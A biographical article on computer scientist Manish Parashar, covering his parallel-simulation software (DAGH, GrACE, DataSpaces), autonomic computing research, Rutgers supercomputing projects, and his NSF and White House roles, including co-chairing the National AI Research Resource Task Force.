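# Manish Parashar's career in computing research and science policy

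## Education and early work on parallel simulations, 1988–2009

Manish Parashar is a computer scientist who writes software for very large scientific calculations and has held federal posts that shape which computers American researchers can use. He joined Rutgers University in New Jersey in 1997 and founded a research institute there in 2012. From 2018 to 2023 he directed the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American university research. He also co-chaired the task force that planned a National AI Research Resource. He now runs the Scientific Computing and Imaging (SCI) Institute at the University of Utah and is the university's first chief AI officer. These posts and dates come from his first-person *Bio-sketch of Manish Parashar, Ph.D* (SCI Institute, 2026).

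High-performance computing (HPC) means running one large calculation, such as a black-hole simulation on 128 processors of one machine, on many processors at once, usually on a supercomputer. Distributed computing makes separate computers, often in different places, work together over a network, for example by splitting a job between a university's own servers and machines rented from Amazon. Those computers may have different owners and speeds, and some may fail partway through a job. Cyberinfrastructure is the wider term for the computers, data stores, networks, software and expert staff that researchers share.

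### Education and first posts

Parashar earned a bachelor's degree in electronics and telecommunications from Bombay University in 1988, then a master's and a doctorate in computer engineering from Syracuse University, both dated 1994. His thesis, *Interpretive Performance Prediction for High Performance Parallel Computing*, dealt with estimating how well a parallel program will run. This is hard because processors also spend time exchanging data and waiting for one another, so doubling their number seldom halves the running time. Much of his later software was designed to reduce the time lost in these two ways.

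Parashar went to the University of Texas at Austin as a postdoctoral researcher in 1994, became a research associate there in 1995 and taught as an adjunct assistant professor in 1996–97. In July 1997 he joined the electrical and computer engineering faculty at Rutgers, where he became an associate professor in 2002 and a full professor in 2005. According to his SCI Institute biosketch, he kept the Texas research post until 2005.

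### Adaptive mesh refinement

A simulation of a fluid or a gravitational field typically divides space into a grid, or mesh, of cells and updates each cell from its neighbours at each time step. Smaller cells give a more accurate answer but require more computation. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, fine cells matter mainly near local features, and researchers may not know beforehand where those features will appear. Adaptive mesh refinement (AMR) uses a fine grid only where detail is needed, and moves it as the simulation changes. Parashar worked with an AMR scheme that Berger and Oliger published in 1984. It covers the whole domain with a coarse grid, flags the regions that need more resolution, lays a finer grid over them, and repeats the process on the finer grid.

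Refining a grid only where small cells are needed can greatly reduce the work in a simulation. For example, a uniform grid with 1,024 cells on each side has about 1.07 billion cells. An adaptive grid could start with 256 cells on each side, or 16.8 million in all, and refine one tenth of the volume once and one hundredth of it twice. Each refinement halves the cell width, so eight small cells fit into each larger one. The first refinement adds 13.4 million cells and the second adds 10.7 million. The total is about 41 million, some 26 times fewer than in the uniform grid, and the smallest cells are the same size as the uniform grid's. The difference in work is even larger because small cells also need shorter time steps. If the time step halves whenever the cell width does, the uniform grid needs about 50 times as many cell updates.

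The method requires extra programming even on one processor. Parashar, Browne and colleagues (1997) complained in *A Common Data Management Infrastructure for Adaptive Algorithms for PDE Solutions* that the bookkeeping code "overwhelms the actual computations". On many processors, the program must also redistribute the work when the fine region moves, because otherwise the processor that holds that region has too much to do and the others sit idle. It cannot scatter cells freely to even out the load, because neighbouring cells exchange values at every step, and fine cells also exchange values with the coarse cells beneath them. The redistribution has to be quick, since the program repeats it every few steps.

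### DAGH and GrACE

Parashar's solution was DAGH (Distributed Adaptive Grid Hierarchy), a software library he developed with the Texas computer scientist James Browne. *On partitioning dynamic adaptive grid hierarchies* (Parashar and Browne, 1996) describes how it divides the work. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *DAGH Users*, the developers built the library for an NSF "Grand Challenge" physics project, led by Richard Matzner, that aimed to compute the gravitational waves from encounters between pairs of black holes.

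DAGH relies on a space-filling curve, a path that visits every cell of a grid once. The version named after the mathematician David Hilbert always steps to an adjacent cell and finishes one quarter of a square before it enters the next. A stretch of the path therefore covers a compact patch of space, so a two- or three-dimensional grid can be divided by cutting a line. Parashar and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

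1. The program divides the base grid into blocks, whose size balances computing against communication.
2. It lists the blocks in the order in which the curve visits them.
3. It gives each block a cost equal to its computing load.
4. When a region needs refinement, the program replaces that part of the list with the list for the finer grid, and adds the coarse and fine costs together.
5. It cuts the list into consecutive pieces of roughly equal total cost, one for each processor.

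Step 4 keeps a coarse cell and the fine cells on top of it in the same block, which puts them on the same processor. Data passed between grid levels therefore never has to cross the network.

The small illustrative example below shows how the cuts work on a 4-by-4 grid, with cells numbered in the order a Hilbert curve visits them.

```
 6   7  10  11
 5   8   9  12
 4   3  14  13
 1   2  15  16
```

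If every cell takes one unit of work, each of four processors gets four units, or one quarter of the square. Refining cell 6, in the top left corner, adds four small cells, so its work rises from one unit to five and the total rises from 16 to 20. Each processor should now have five units.

| Processor | Cells before | Work before | Cells after refining cell 6 | Work after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
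| 1 | 1–4 | 4 | 1–5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 9–12 | 4 | 7–11 | 5 |
| 4 | 13–16 | 4 | 12–16 | 5 |

Only cells 5, 7, 8 and 12 move to a different processor, and every share is still a connected patch. The list doesn't keep all neighbours together. Cells 2 and 15 touch on the grid but are at opposite ends of the list, so their processors have to exchange data.

Scientists using DAGH supplied a driver program and the routines for the physics, and the library handled grids, storage and distribution, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Introduction to DAGH*.

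In the 1997 paper, the team tested the library on H3expresso, a program for Einstein's equations from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The DAGH version ran faster than a hand-written Fortran version at every processor count tested. Both ran on a single uniform grid, so the comparison shows that the library added little overhead but doesn't measure the benefit of adaptive refinement. In another test, with a base grid of 8 by 8 by 8 cells and six levels of refinement, transfers between coarse and fine grids needed no communication between processors. The team also timed a related data structure, built for irregular meshes, on an IBM workstation. Looking up an object took 2 microseconds when the structure was empty and 8 microseconds when it held a million objects.

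The developers' list of DAGH users includes work on neutron stars, oil reservoirs, composite materials and seismology, although some entries describe plans. Outside the group, the simulation package AMROC uses DAGH's space-filling curve in its partitioner, according to its documentation, *Blockstructured Adaptive Mesh Refinement in object-oriented C++*. At Rutgers the library became GrACE, the Grid Adaptive Computational Engine. Parashar is the only author named on the version 0.1 notes, *GrACE* (1999), but the library clearly built on his work with Browne, since users could convert a DAGH program by changing one setting and a few file and class names. Sasidharan (2025) still uses the underlying technique, ordering data along space-filling curves to divide meshes on current many-core machines.

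Giving each processor the same total work did not keep them all busy. In the example above, processor 2 holds all the fine cells. If every processor must finish its coarse cells before the fine ones can start, processor 2 updates its single coarse cell and then waits for the others to finish five each. The others then wait while processor 2 updates its four fine cells. The step takes nine units of time, when a perfect division would take five. Li and Parashar (2003), in *Dynamic Load Partitioning Strategies for Managing Data of Space and Time Heterogeneity*, traced this waiting to the fast "greedy" method that made the cuts in a single pass along the list.

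Li and Parashar proposed two changes to the group's earlier "greedy" method of dividing work among processors. One sorts the blocks by depth of refinement and distributes each group separately, deepest first, taking into account the work already assigned. The other arranges the processors in a tree of groups and corrects imbalances within the smallest group where possible, so that the processors seldom all have to stop and exchange information. They tested both on a simulation of a fluid instability, using 16 to 128 processors of an IBM supercomputer in San Diego. Compared with the greedy method, sorting by level cut the running time by 48.8% on average, grouping the processors cut it by 52.9%, and the two together cut it by 57.3%. These savings are large, but they come from one application and were measured only against the group's own method, so they are better evidence of how much time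 that method wasted than of how it compared with rival packages.

### Autonomic computing

The greedy method still worked well on uniform problems, but uneven ones called for the newer methods. A simulation could change from one kind to the other as it ran, so a person or a program had to keep choosing between methods. In *GridARM*, Chandra, Parashar and Hariri proposed automating the management of such runs on "computational grids", meaning pools of computers that belong to different organisations, not grids of cells. Salim Hariri, by then at the University of Arizona, had been Parashar's doctoral adviser.

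Their wider programme was autonomic computing, which meant building computer systems that monitor and adjust themselves within goals set by people. IBM had launched the idea in 2001 with a warning that systems were becoming too complex to manage by hand. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, and Parashar and Hariri develop the comparison in their 2005 overview, *Autonomic Computing*. The body keeps blood sugar between about 0.06% and 0.18% by releasing adrenaline or insulin and by changing appetite, without conscious decision. A computer system also has vital quantities, such as processor load and free memory.

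The control cycle has four stages. The system monitors itself and its surroundings through sensors, and analyses the readings to see whether a vital quantity has left its permitted range. If one has, the system uses stored knowledge of what works to plan a change, then acts on the plan. Parashar and Hariri run this cycle in two loops. When the load on one machine passes a threshold, a local loop applies an existing remedy, such as giving that machine a smaller piece of the problem. But if the whole system is overloaded, repeating local remedies everywhere can make matters worse. A global loop then installs a new behaviour, which may come from machine learning or a person.

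*AutoMate enabling autonomic applications on the grid* (Bhat, Liu and colleagues, 2003), which Parashar and Hariri co-wrote, introduced AutoMate, working software that implemented the cycle. *Enabling Autonomic Grid Applications* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2005) describes AutoMate's main parts. Accord attaches if-then rules to each component of a program, and users can add or replace rules during a run. Rudder coordinates the components through software agents. Meteor finds data and services by their content, using the Hilbert curve to order keywords as DAGH had used it to order cells.

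One demonstration simulated a forest fire. A rule declared the load unbalanced when the difference in use between machines exceeded 0.5, and another chose between two ways of dividing the forest according to whether the system was overloaded. A second application looked for the best place to drill an oil well. Its rules picked one search algorithm for large, smooth reservoirs and another for those with many scattered peaks. The paper plots the successive guesses for the well's position and the cost of each, but does not compare the outcome with an engineer's choice. According to the paper, running the rules slows a program down, but the greater robustness is worth the slowdown.

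CometCloud applied the same approach to rented machines. In *Investigating the use of autonomic cloudbursts for high-throughput medical image registration*, Kim, Parashar and colleagues (2009) studied how to align medical images using "cloudbursts", which add rented machines when local ones run short. CometCloud's *Image Registration* describes a test with 500 tasks, a budget of $3, up to 25 fast but expensive machines at Rutgers and up to 100 slower, cheaper ones from Amazon. A scheduler reviewed progress every minute. It began with ten machines of each kind, because there was no record of what a task cost, and then took all 25 at Rutgers. When spending ran high, it gave up some of those and rented more from Amazon. When only 22 tasks remained, it released 78 Amazon machines that would have sat idle.

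The job finished within budget in about 13 minutes. That was close to the time that 25 Rutgers machines needed alone, at a much lower cost, but 100 Amazon machines without the scheduler were faster. The team concluded that anyone who can rent without limit should rent as many machines as possible, and that the scheduler helps when machines and money are both scarce.

A companion experiment combined Amazon's machines with TeraGrid, a network of research supercomputers, to run 128 simulations of an underground reservoir. The scheduler could aim to finish sooner, save scarce supercomputer time, or cope with failures. CometCloud's *Ensemble Kalman Filter* describes the work as a proof of concept, not a systematic analysis of performance. In *Autonomic Cloud Computing* (2012), other researchers listed CometCloud among earlier systems for managing work on clouds. The larger goal, a system that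 manages itself as a whole, remained unmet. Parashar and Hariri had reported progress on separate abilities, such as self-repair and self-tuning, but they called the complete system an open problem.

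## Rutgers, large-scale data and a new institute, 2009–2018

From 2009 to 2011 Parashar was a programme director in NSF's Office of Cyberinfrastructure, a forerunner of the office he later led. According to his SCI Institute biosketch, he managed a research portfolio of about $150 million covering computational science, cloud computing, data-intensive research and the upkeep of scientific software. He kept his professorship at Rutgers throughout.

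According to the biosketch, Parashar established Software Infrastructure for Sustained Innovation (SI2). A research grant typically pays for writing a program and ends a few years later, but other scientists may rely on the program for much longer, and somebody has to repair it and adapt it to new machines. SI2 was meant to support software over that longer life. Parashar also arranged partnerships with the UK and China under SI2, which led to joint calls for proposals from 2012. He set up CI TraCS, a fellowship programme for computational scientists, and helped create a programme on cloud computing.

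### The institute and the university's computing office

In March 2012 Rutgers launched the Rutgers Discovery Informatics Institute (RDI2), with Parashar as director. R&D World's *Rutgers, IBM to Build HPC Center focused on Big Data Analytics* (2012) lists the institute's aims as giving companies in and around New Jersey access to HPC and expert help, training students and the state's workforce, and serving Rutgers researchers who worked with very large data sets. Rutgers agreed to buy hardware and software from IBM and named its two-rack Blue Gene/P supercomputer Excalibur.

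The offer to companies was unusual because only eight of the country's 62 scientific computing centres had industrial partnership programmes, and no other supercomputer in New Jersey was open to commercial users. The New Jersey Governor's Office expected the machine to become one of the ten most powerful academic supercomputers in the world (*Lt. Governor Kim Guadagno On Hand To ‘Power Up’ Rutgers University Institute’s*, 2012).

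Although Rutgers had RDI2, a research institute, it still lacked a central office for research computing. Since 2011, Parashar and Helen Berman, a chemist and a founder of the Worldwide Protein Data Bank, had led a planning committee that lobbied for one, according to Rutgers OARC's *About OARC*. The university's president, Robert Barchi, created the Office of Advanced Research Computing (OARC) in February 2015. In *Announcing the Office of Advanced Research Computing* (2015), he named Berman and Parashar interim associate vice presidents. A permanent head, J. Barr von Oehsen, replaced them in spring 2016. OARC then provided computing, storage and training to the whole university, while RDI2 continued its research and ran some large systems of its own.

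### Simulations that outran their disks

A supercomputer holds a running simulation in memory, which is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off. It saves results to much slower disks. According to the 2014 paper *Run-time extensibility and librarization of simulation software*, copying a top machine's whole memory to storage took about an hour, even at full speed. If a simulation stopped to save everything after each hour of calculation, it would spend half its time writing. Scientists can save less often, but then they miss what happens in between. Any program that analyses the results also has to read the files back.

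Data staging avoids the files by holding data in the memory of some of the supercomputer's machines, which run no simulation. The simulation sends its output to these machines over the internal network and goes back to calculating, while other programs fetch what they need. The main alternative, in-situ processing, analyses the data on the same processors that run the simulation. That moves less data but takes processor time from the simulation.

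### DataSpaces

Parashar's group developed its staging software, DataSpaces, with Scott Klasky of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Docan, Parashar and Klasky presented it in *DataSpaces*. Parashar was working at NSF at the time, according to a note in the paper's journal version. The three researchers tested the software on a fusion problem. Fusion scientists wanted to simulate the core and edge of a plasma, the hot charged gas in a reactor, with separate programs that ran at the same time and had to exchange their latest results.

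Programs that use DataSpaces treat the staging memory as one shared space and request data by its coordinates. The DataSpaces *Manual* gives working code for version 1 of the software, in which an exchange works as follows.

1. The user starts the staging servers. A configuration file sets the size of the simulated domain, such as 128 by 128 by 128 cells, and the number of versions of each variable to keep, such as ten.
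2. When the simulation finishes a time step, it takes a lock that stops other programs from changing the data.
3. It calls `put` with the variable's name, a version number, and the coordinates of the lowest and highest corners of the region it is sending.
4. The servers store the values in memory and index their location. The simulation releases the lock and starts its next step.
5. The analysis program takes a lock for reading and calls `get` with the name, the version and the corners of the region it wants.
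6. The servers look up that region and supply the values, and the analysis program releases its lock.

The servers divide the index among themselves. In the manual's example they use a Hilbert curve for this, as DAGH had for its grids.

Suppose a simulation has calculated the temperature in every cell of that domain, and a scientist wants only the values in a box in the middle, where a flame is burning. The two calls would contain the following.

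| | `put` by the simulation | `get` by the analysis program |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | temperature | temperature |
| Version (time step) | 7 | 7 |
| Lowest corner | (0, 0, 0) | (48, 48, 48) |
| Highest corner | (127, 127, 127) | (79, 79, 79) |
| Values transferred | 2,097,152 | 32,768 |

The analysis program receives one sixty-fourth of the data, and its author doesn't need to know which server holds that portion. In a large run, each processor would `put` only its own block of cells, and the servers would assemble the box from several blocks.

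The user also chooses how closely to synchronize the two programs. With a "generic" lock, the simulation runs at its own pace, so the analysis program may request data that does not exist yet. With a "custom" lock, the two take turns, so the analysis program misses nothing, but the simulation has to wait for it at every step.

The DataSpaces website lists production uses in fusion and turbulent combustion. Scientists can also have the software notify them or start an analysis when an event they specify occurs in the data. Outside physics, *Region Templates* (2014) describes an image-analysis system that used DataSpaces to pass image regions between processing stages. However, staging needs extra machines, and, as *Wilkins* (2024) notes, someone has to add `put` and `get` calls to every participating program.

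### A test on solid-state drives

Memory is also expensive, and a large simulation can fill it. In *Using Intel Optane Devices for In-situ Data Staging in HPC Workflows*, Subedi, Davis and colleagues (2018) tried extending the staging area onto solid-state drives. They compared Optane, a new type of drive from Intel, with one of Intel's conventional flash drives. All five researchers, including Parashar, worked at RDI2.

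They first measured the drives alone. When each process sent small requests one at a time, Optane wrote up to 1,005 megabytes a second and the flash drive wrote 128. With larger requests and a long queue, Optane wrote 2,171 megabytes a second and read 2,530, while the flash drive wrote 864 and read 1,217.

The team then changed DataSpaces so that its servers kept staged data in a file on the drive, which the operating system let them read and write as if it were memory. The test used three machines, each with 72 processor cores and 192 gigabytes of memory. One machine ran 64 writing processes, another ran 64 reading processes, and the third ran the staging servers. In each of ten steps, the writers sent 4 gigabytes and the readers fetched the same amount.

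Ordinary memory was fastest for writing, followed by Optane and then flash. Reading times were similar for all three in most tests because the operating system kept much of the file in memory, which hid the drive's delay. Running several servers on the staging machine instead of one shortened response times.

The experiment was small, with at most 40 gigabytes of data from all ten steps, which fitted easily into the staging machine's memory. The results therefore provide little evidence about reading once memory is full, which is when staging would need the drives most. Subedi and colleagues thought Optane would probably replace flash drives in HPC machines, but Intel began to close its Optane business in 2022, as Smith (2022) reported in *Intel To Wind Down Optane Memory Business*.

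Tuccari, Sciacca and colleagues (2025), in *Exascale In-situ visualization for Astronomy & Cosmology*, still describe writing large data sets to disk, the problem that staging addresses, as a bottleneck on the newest supercomputers. Many simulations now also feed data to AI models that train while the simulation runs. Tummalapalli, Park and colleagues (2025), in *In-Transit Data Transport Strategies for Coupled AI-Simulation Workflow Patterns*, name DataSpaces among the common tools for moving such data, although they did not test it themselves.

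In those tests, on the Aurora supercomputer in Illinois, the best method depended on the arrangement. Passing data through local memory worked well when each machine ran both a simulation and AI training. On 512 machines, sending 32 megabytes this way took about as long as one step of calculation, while using the shared file system took about ten times as long. But when many simulations fed a single AI model, the file system did best overall. On 128 machines, it clearly outperformed an in-memory store for messages under 10 megabytes, and the two performed about equally on larger ones.

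DataSpaces is also part of ADIOS2, the current version of an Oak Ridge package that handles input and output for large simulations. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) cites ADIOS2 as a current option for moving data when decisions must be made in near real time. *Multi-GPU Hybrid Particle-in-Cell Monte Carlo Simulations for Exascale Computing Systems* (2026) uses ADIOS2 to analyse a simulation as it runs, but relies on a component other than DataSpaces, so the package's popularity is weak evidence that people use DataSpaces itself. The latest release listed in DataSpaces' *News* dates from October 2022.

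### Ocean data by post

RDI2 also ran computing services that scientists used every day. The largest was for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, an NSF facility that collects measurements from instruments in the sea and publishes them online. The Rutgers team operated the systems that store the data and deliver it to users. Parashar's biosketch says he led the design, development, deployment and operation of these systems. IEEE Computer Society's *Manish Parashar* says only that he deployed and operated them.

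The facility had high-definition cameras on the ocean floor that streamed video in real time. In NJEdge's *Guiding Responsible AI Innovation at the Nexus of Research and Real-World Impact*, Parashar recalls that oceanographers were thrilled, but that smaller universities wrote to say they could neither download nor store the footage, and asked whether his team could "load it on a hard drive and FedEx it to us". A terabyte of video takes about 22 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection, even if nobody else is using it.

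Parashar tells the story to argue that publishing data is not enough if many researchers lack the means to use it. It is his own recollection, and he doesn't say how many universities wrote. He was already working on shared access to data in 2016, when, according to his website, RDI2 won a $4 million NSF grant for a "Virtual Data Collaboratory", a regional system to support research that depends on large data sets.

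### Caliburn

In 2016 RDI2 installed a much larger supercomputer, Caliburn, with a $10 million award from New Jersey's Higher Education Leasing Fund. The project also included a smaller system that opened to Rutgers researchers that January, a modular data centre and network connections. Parashar headed the project and designed Caliburn with Ivan Rodero, RDI2's associate director for technical operations.

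According to the Rutgers announcement on Newswise, Caliburn had 560 linked computers with 20,160 processor cores and 140 terabytes of memory. Each computer had a 400-gigabyte solid-state drive. The system performed 603 trillion calculations a second on the standard test for supercomputers.

The announcement ranked Caliburn 165th in the world in June 2016, but TOP500, which compiles the ranking, lists it as 167th in its record *Caliburn*. Rutgers also ranked it second among Big Ten universities, eighth among US academic institutions and 49th among academic institutions worldwide. That was a strong position for a state university, though well short of the world top ten that New Jersey had predicted for RDI2's first machine. Caliburn's speed did not change, but newer machines had pushed it down to 454th by November 2017.

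Universities, companies and state offices in New Jersey could apply to use Caliburn. A committee reviewed their proposals and awarded computing time for six months, according to Rutgers OARC's *Caliburn*. Rutgers University's *Caliburn, New Jersey’s Supercomputer, Catalyzes Cutting-Edge Research* describes several projects. Grace Brannigan's group at Rutgers–Camden studied how small mutations in proteins affect signals between neurons, and Gyorgy Matyasfalvi tested software on plans for expanding a power grid under thousands of possible levels of demand. RDI2 managed the machine until 2019, when OARC took over, and Rutgers retired it in 2021.

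### Honours and professional offices

ADIOS, a wider Oak Ridge software package that includes DataSpaces, won a 2013 R&D 100 Award, which R&D Magazine gives to new technologies. *ADIOS Wins Big* (2013), from Oak Ridge's computing centre, OLCF, names Klasky as the project's leader and Rutgers as one of the four institutions that developed it. Rutgers University's *Green process for producing concrete, software for managing big data* describes DataSpaces as Rutgers' primary contribution. Parashar's biosketch calls DataSpaces the winner, but the DataSpaces team itself announced that the software had won "as part of ADIOS". Parashar and his students therefore share the award with the other ADIOS developers.

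He became a fellow of the engineering society IEEE in 2011 and of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2012. The biosketch lists both fellowships but not the work they recognised. The Association for Computing Machinery made him a fellow in 2020 for contributions to high-performance parallel and distributed computing and to computational science.

Parashar received two research awards in 2023. The Achievement Award in High Performance Distributed Computing (HPDC) recognized his work on computational methods, data management and in-situ computing, and his international leadership in cyberinfrastructure and translational computer science, meaning research that includes putting its results into use. The citation for the IEEE Computer Society's Sidney Fernbach Memorial Award lists distributed HPC systems and applications, "data-driven workflows, and translational impact".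 The HPDC citation comes closer to describing the staging work, although neither citation names DataSpaces.

Parashar was the founding chair of the IEEE Computer Society's technical community on high-performance computing from 2016 to 2025. According to his website, he was elected editor-in-chief of the journal *IEEE Transactions on Parallel and Distributed Systems* in June 2017, for a term that began in January 2018. His editorship probably ended in 2020, the year given in his biosketch. His eScience 2019 conference biography still lists him as editor.

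## The National Science Foundation, the White House and the AI research resource, 2018–2024

Parashar returned to NSF in early 2018 to direct its Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure (OAC). The office funds shared cyberinfrastructure, from supercomputers to software, and training for the people who build, run and use it. OAC belongs to NSF's computing directorate but serves every field of science. Parashar succeeded Irene Qualters, who had led the office since April 2014 and stayed at NSF as a senior adviser, according to Wright's *New NSF Appointments* (2018).

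OAC mostly pays universities to run these systems and doesn't run them itself. Its director sets the strategy, plans the large purchases and oversees the spending, which Parashar put at about $225 million a year in his SCI Institute biosketch.

He held the post on an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets people from universities and similar bodies fill federal posts temporarily. He remained a university employee throughout, first at Rutgers and then at Utah. The assignment began in February 2018, according to an IEEE Computer Society conference biography, and ended in May 2023. Such assignments let NSF bring in directors who have built the kind of system they are funding. But a director's own university can compete for the office's grants, so NSF has to keep the director out of those decisions.

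### A plan for shared computing

As director, Parashar developed a plan for what he called a national cyberinfrastructure ecosystem. In *Transforming Science in the 21st Century* (Parashar, 2020), he presented it to astronomers who were setting priorities for their field. He argued that scientific needs and computing technology were both changing fast, and that the shared systems had to change with them. He also wanted NSF to plan the parts together. An astronomer can't make much use of a fast computer, for example, if the campus network can't deliver the telescope's images.

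Separate "blueprints" covered computing, services that coordinate the different systems, and international networks. The computing investments he listed in 2020 fall into four groups.

| Type | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership-class | The largest calculations | A first-phase machine, the largest conventional-processor system on a US campus |
| Capacity | Large numbers of researchers with more ordinary needs | Expanse and Bridges-2 |
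| Exploratory | Trying out new kinds of hardware | Ookami |
| Commercial cloud | Renting companies' machines | CloudBank |

NSF expected a second leadership-class system with at least ten times the capability of the first. The plan also distinguished three groups with different training needs: scientists who develop new computing tools, scientists who use them, and the professional staff who install and support them.

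Wright credits some of this to Qualters: a vision for the office's role, larger data and software programmes, and a new emphasis on training. Parashar's clearest contribution was trying to fit these pieces into one plan.

### The White House and the pandemic

Parashar also co-chaired the committee that updated the National Strategic Computing Initiative, a government-wide programme to keep the country ahead in advanced computing. In 2020 he was assistant director for strategic computing at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). According to his biosketch, he led the planning there for a strategy on future computing systems, and set up and later co-chaired an interagency subcommittee to pursue it.

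In March 2020, government agencies, companies and universities formed the COVID-19 HPC Consortium to provide computing time for research on the disease. Parashar was one of its leaders. A scientist who wanted to test thousands of drug molecules against a viral protein, for example, could submit one proposal to the consortium instead of finding out which supercomputers had time available and applying to each owner separately. Reviewers judged the proposal's merit, and the consortium matched it with a member's machine that suited the calculation.

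The members had to work out these arrangements after the emergency had begun. Parashar and Amy Friedlander, an NSF colleague, argued for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which would have computers and experts ready before the next emergency. At OSTP he led work on the idea. According to his biosketch, this work led to a public request for information and a blueprint. The biosketch, dated August 2026, mentions no working reserve, so the proposal probably stopped at the planning stage.

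### Congress asks for a plan

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 led to Parashar's best-known federal assignment. Congress directed NSF, in consultation with OSTP, to set up a task force on a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the law defined as a system that would give researchers and students computing power, AI-ready data sets, educational tools and user support. The Task Force had to study whether the system was feasible and advisable and propose a roadmap for creating and sustaining it, but could not create or fund the system itself.

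NSF and OSTP launched the NAIRR Task Force in June 2021 with 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. Parashar was not an original co-chair. The membership list in the Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) gives the following dates.

| Agency | First co-chair | Second co-chair |
|---|---|---|
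| NSF | Erwin Gianchandani, July–October 2021 | Manish Parashar, from October 2021 |
| OSTP | Lynne Parker, July 2021–August 2022 | Tess deBlanc-Knowles, from August 2022 |

Parashar therefore served for most of the Task Force's 18 months, including when it released its interim report in May 2022 and its final report in January 2023. The other members included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud, Michael Norman of the University of California San Diego, and Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The group held 11 public meetings, consulted 65 experts and twice asked the public for comments.

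The Task Force concluded that NAIRR was feasible and advisable. Large companies, rich universities and national laboratories had most of the computing power and data that AI research needed. The Task Force believed this drew talented researchers out of universities and narrowed the range of people and ideas in the field.

### Access and resources

The main users would be researchers, teachers and students at American universities and colleges. Non-profit organisations, government agencies, and small companies with certain federal research grants would also qualify. Larger companies could have limited access for research in the public interest.

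These users would share supercomputers, ordinary servers, commercial cloud services, data sets, software and places to test AI systems. They could find and request all of these through one website with a single login. Access would include training and technical support, because researchers new to AI may not know which machine or data set they need.

Larger requests would receive closer review. A community college lecturer whose class would train small models could use a short form to request about $1,000 worth of computing and storage, and staff would reply within two weeks. A research team that needed far more would submit a full proposal, with an estimate of its computing needs, to a panel that met every three months. Federal agencies could also award NAIRR credits with their own research grants. Users might be able to buy resources beyond their free allocation.

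### Governance and safeguards

The Task Force proposed dividing the work because a single agency in control of everything might neglect researchers outside its own mission.

| Body | Who would belong to it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Committee | Senior officials from agencies involved in AI research | Set the direction and choose which resources to include |
| Program Management Office | 8 to 10 federal staff | Help select the operator and oversee its work |
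| Operating Entity | An independent organisation outside government | Run the website, allocate time and support users |
| Resource providers | Universities, federally funded laboratories and companies | Run the computers and data services |
| Advisory boards | Outside experts and users | Advise on science, technology, ethics and users' needs |

A majority of members recommended NSF as the home agency. NSF would pay for the operator, while several agencies would pay for the computers and data. An outside evaluator would check the results.

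The NAIRR Task Force also proposed safeguards for privacy and civil rights. The operator would check data sets before accepting them and quarantine any that raised legal or ethical problems or could lead to discrimination. It would archive the data sets it withdrew so that researchers could study how biased data affects AI systems. An ethics board would help the operator write criteria for judging research proposals. All users would take training every year, and a public register would list each project's team, data, methods and expected results.

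Sensitive data would have its own secure zone, with stricter controls on who could enter and what they could take out. A team studying patients' medical records would work there, while a class working with public photographs would use the open zone, where convenience matters most. The Task Force left the detailed criteria to the operator, so the strength of these protections would depend heavily on which operator was chosen.

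### The $2.6 billion budget

The Task Force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over the first six years, and its individual figures support that total.

| Item | Annual or periodic cost | Six-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, data and other resources | $750 million every two years | $2.25 billion |
| Operating Entity | $55–65 million a year | $330–390 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million a year | $30 million |
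| Total | | $2.61–2.67 billion |

New equipment would arrive every two years because AI hardware becomes outdated quickly, and each purchase would last six years. The plan would cost about $430 million a year, nearly twice the annual budget that Parashar managed at OAC. According to Federal News Network, the Task Force expected NAIRR to begin operating within 21 months if it received enough money.

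### Would it strengthen the cloud companies?

The strongest criticism came in October 2021, while the Task Force was still collecting comments, in a joint response from the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research organisations that study the social effects of technology. According to TelecomTV's *US data scientists warn AI research task force*, they were concerned that public spending on shared infrastructure would go to large technology companies, which would still own and control the machines that researchers used. The AI Now Institute's *Democratize AI?* (2021) therefore argued that the plan fell far short of "democratizing" AI.

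The two organisations suggested other uses for the public money. According to FedScoop, they wanted NSF to expand its existing AI research institutes, support neglected fields and underrepresented students, and give communities harmed by AI a say in its design and use. They also wanted NSF to stop funding research jointly with companies.

Researchers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI replied in The Hill that private companies already dominated AI research and would dominate it further without a public resource. They pointed out that new AI PhDs had once been equally likely to enter universities or industry, but were now twice as likely to choose industry. The researchers had an interest in the outcome, since their institute had led the call for NAIRR in 2020 and its co-director, Fei-Fei Li, sat on the Task Force. Andrew Moore of Google also had a seat. According to FedScoop,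 he favoured a choice of several cloud companies, similar to NSF's CloudBank.

The Task Force's design partly addresses the objection. Commercial clouds would be one source of computing among several, alongside machines at universities and federally funded laboratories, and agencies would choose providers through funding competitions. This would make it harder for one company to control access. But agencies could still buy time from the largest cloud companies. The critics objected to strengthening those companies as a group, so having three of them compete for the money would not resolve the objection. How much the plan strengthened them would depend on how much of the $2.25 billion went into publicly owned machines.

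### The pilot

The Task Force had suggested a pilot that could start while Congress considered the full plan. After leaving NSF, Parashar worked on the pilot as an OSTP consultant in 2023–2024 and, according to his biosketch, coordinated its implementation across agencies. His former NSF office, by then led by Katie Antypas, was responsible for launching it, according to her conference biography.

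The pilot opened in January 2024. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) lists 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, which contributed computing, data, AI models and expertise. NSF could start quickly because it already funded supercomputers and support staff that the pilot could use.

Because private partners donated their resources, the pilot was less open to the charge that it paid large technology companies. The worry about dependence remained, since researchers may build their work around free tools that a company can later withdraw. Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) reported that Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute was still sceptical of the project's goals in April 2024.

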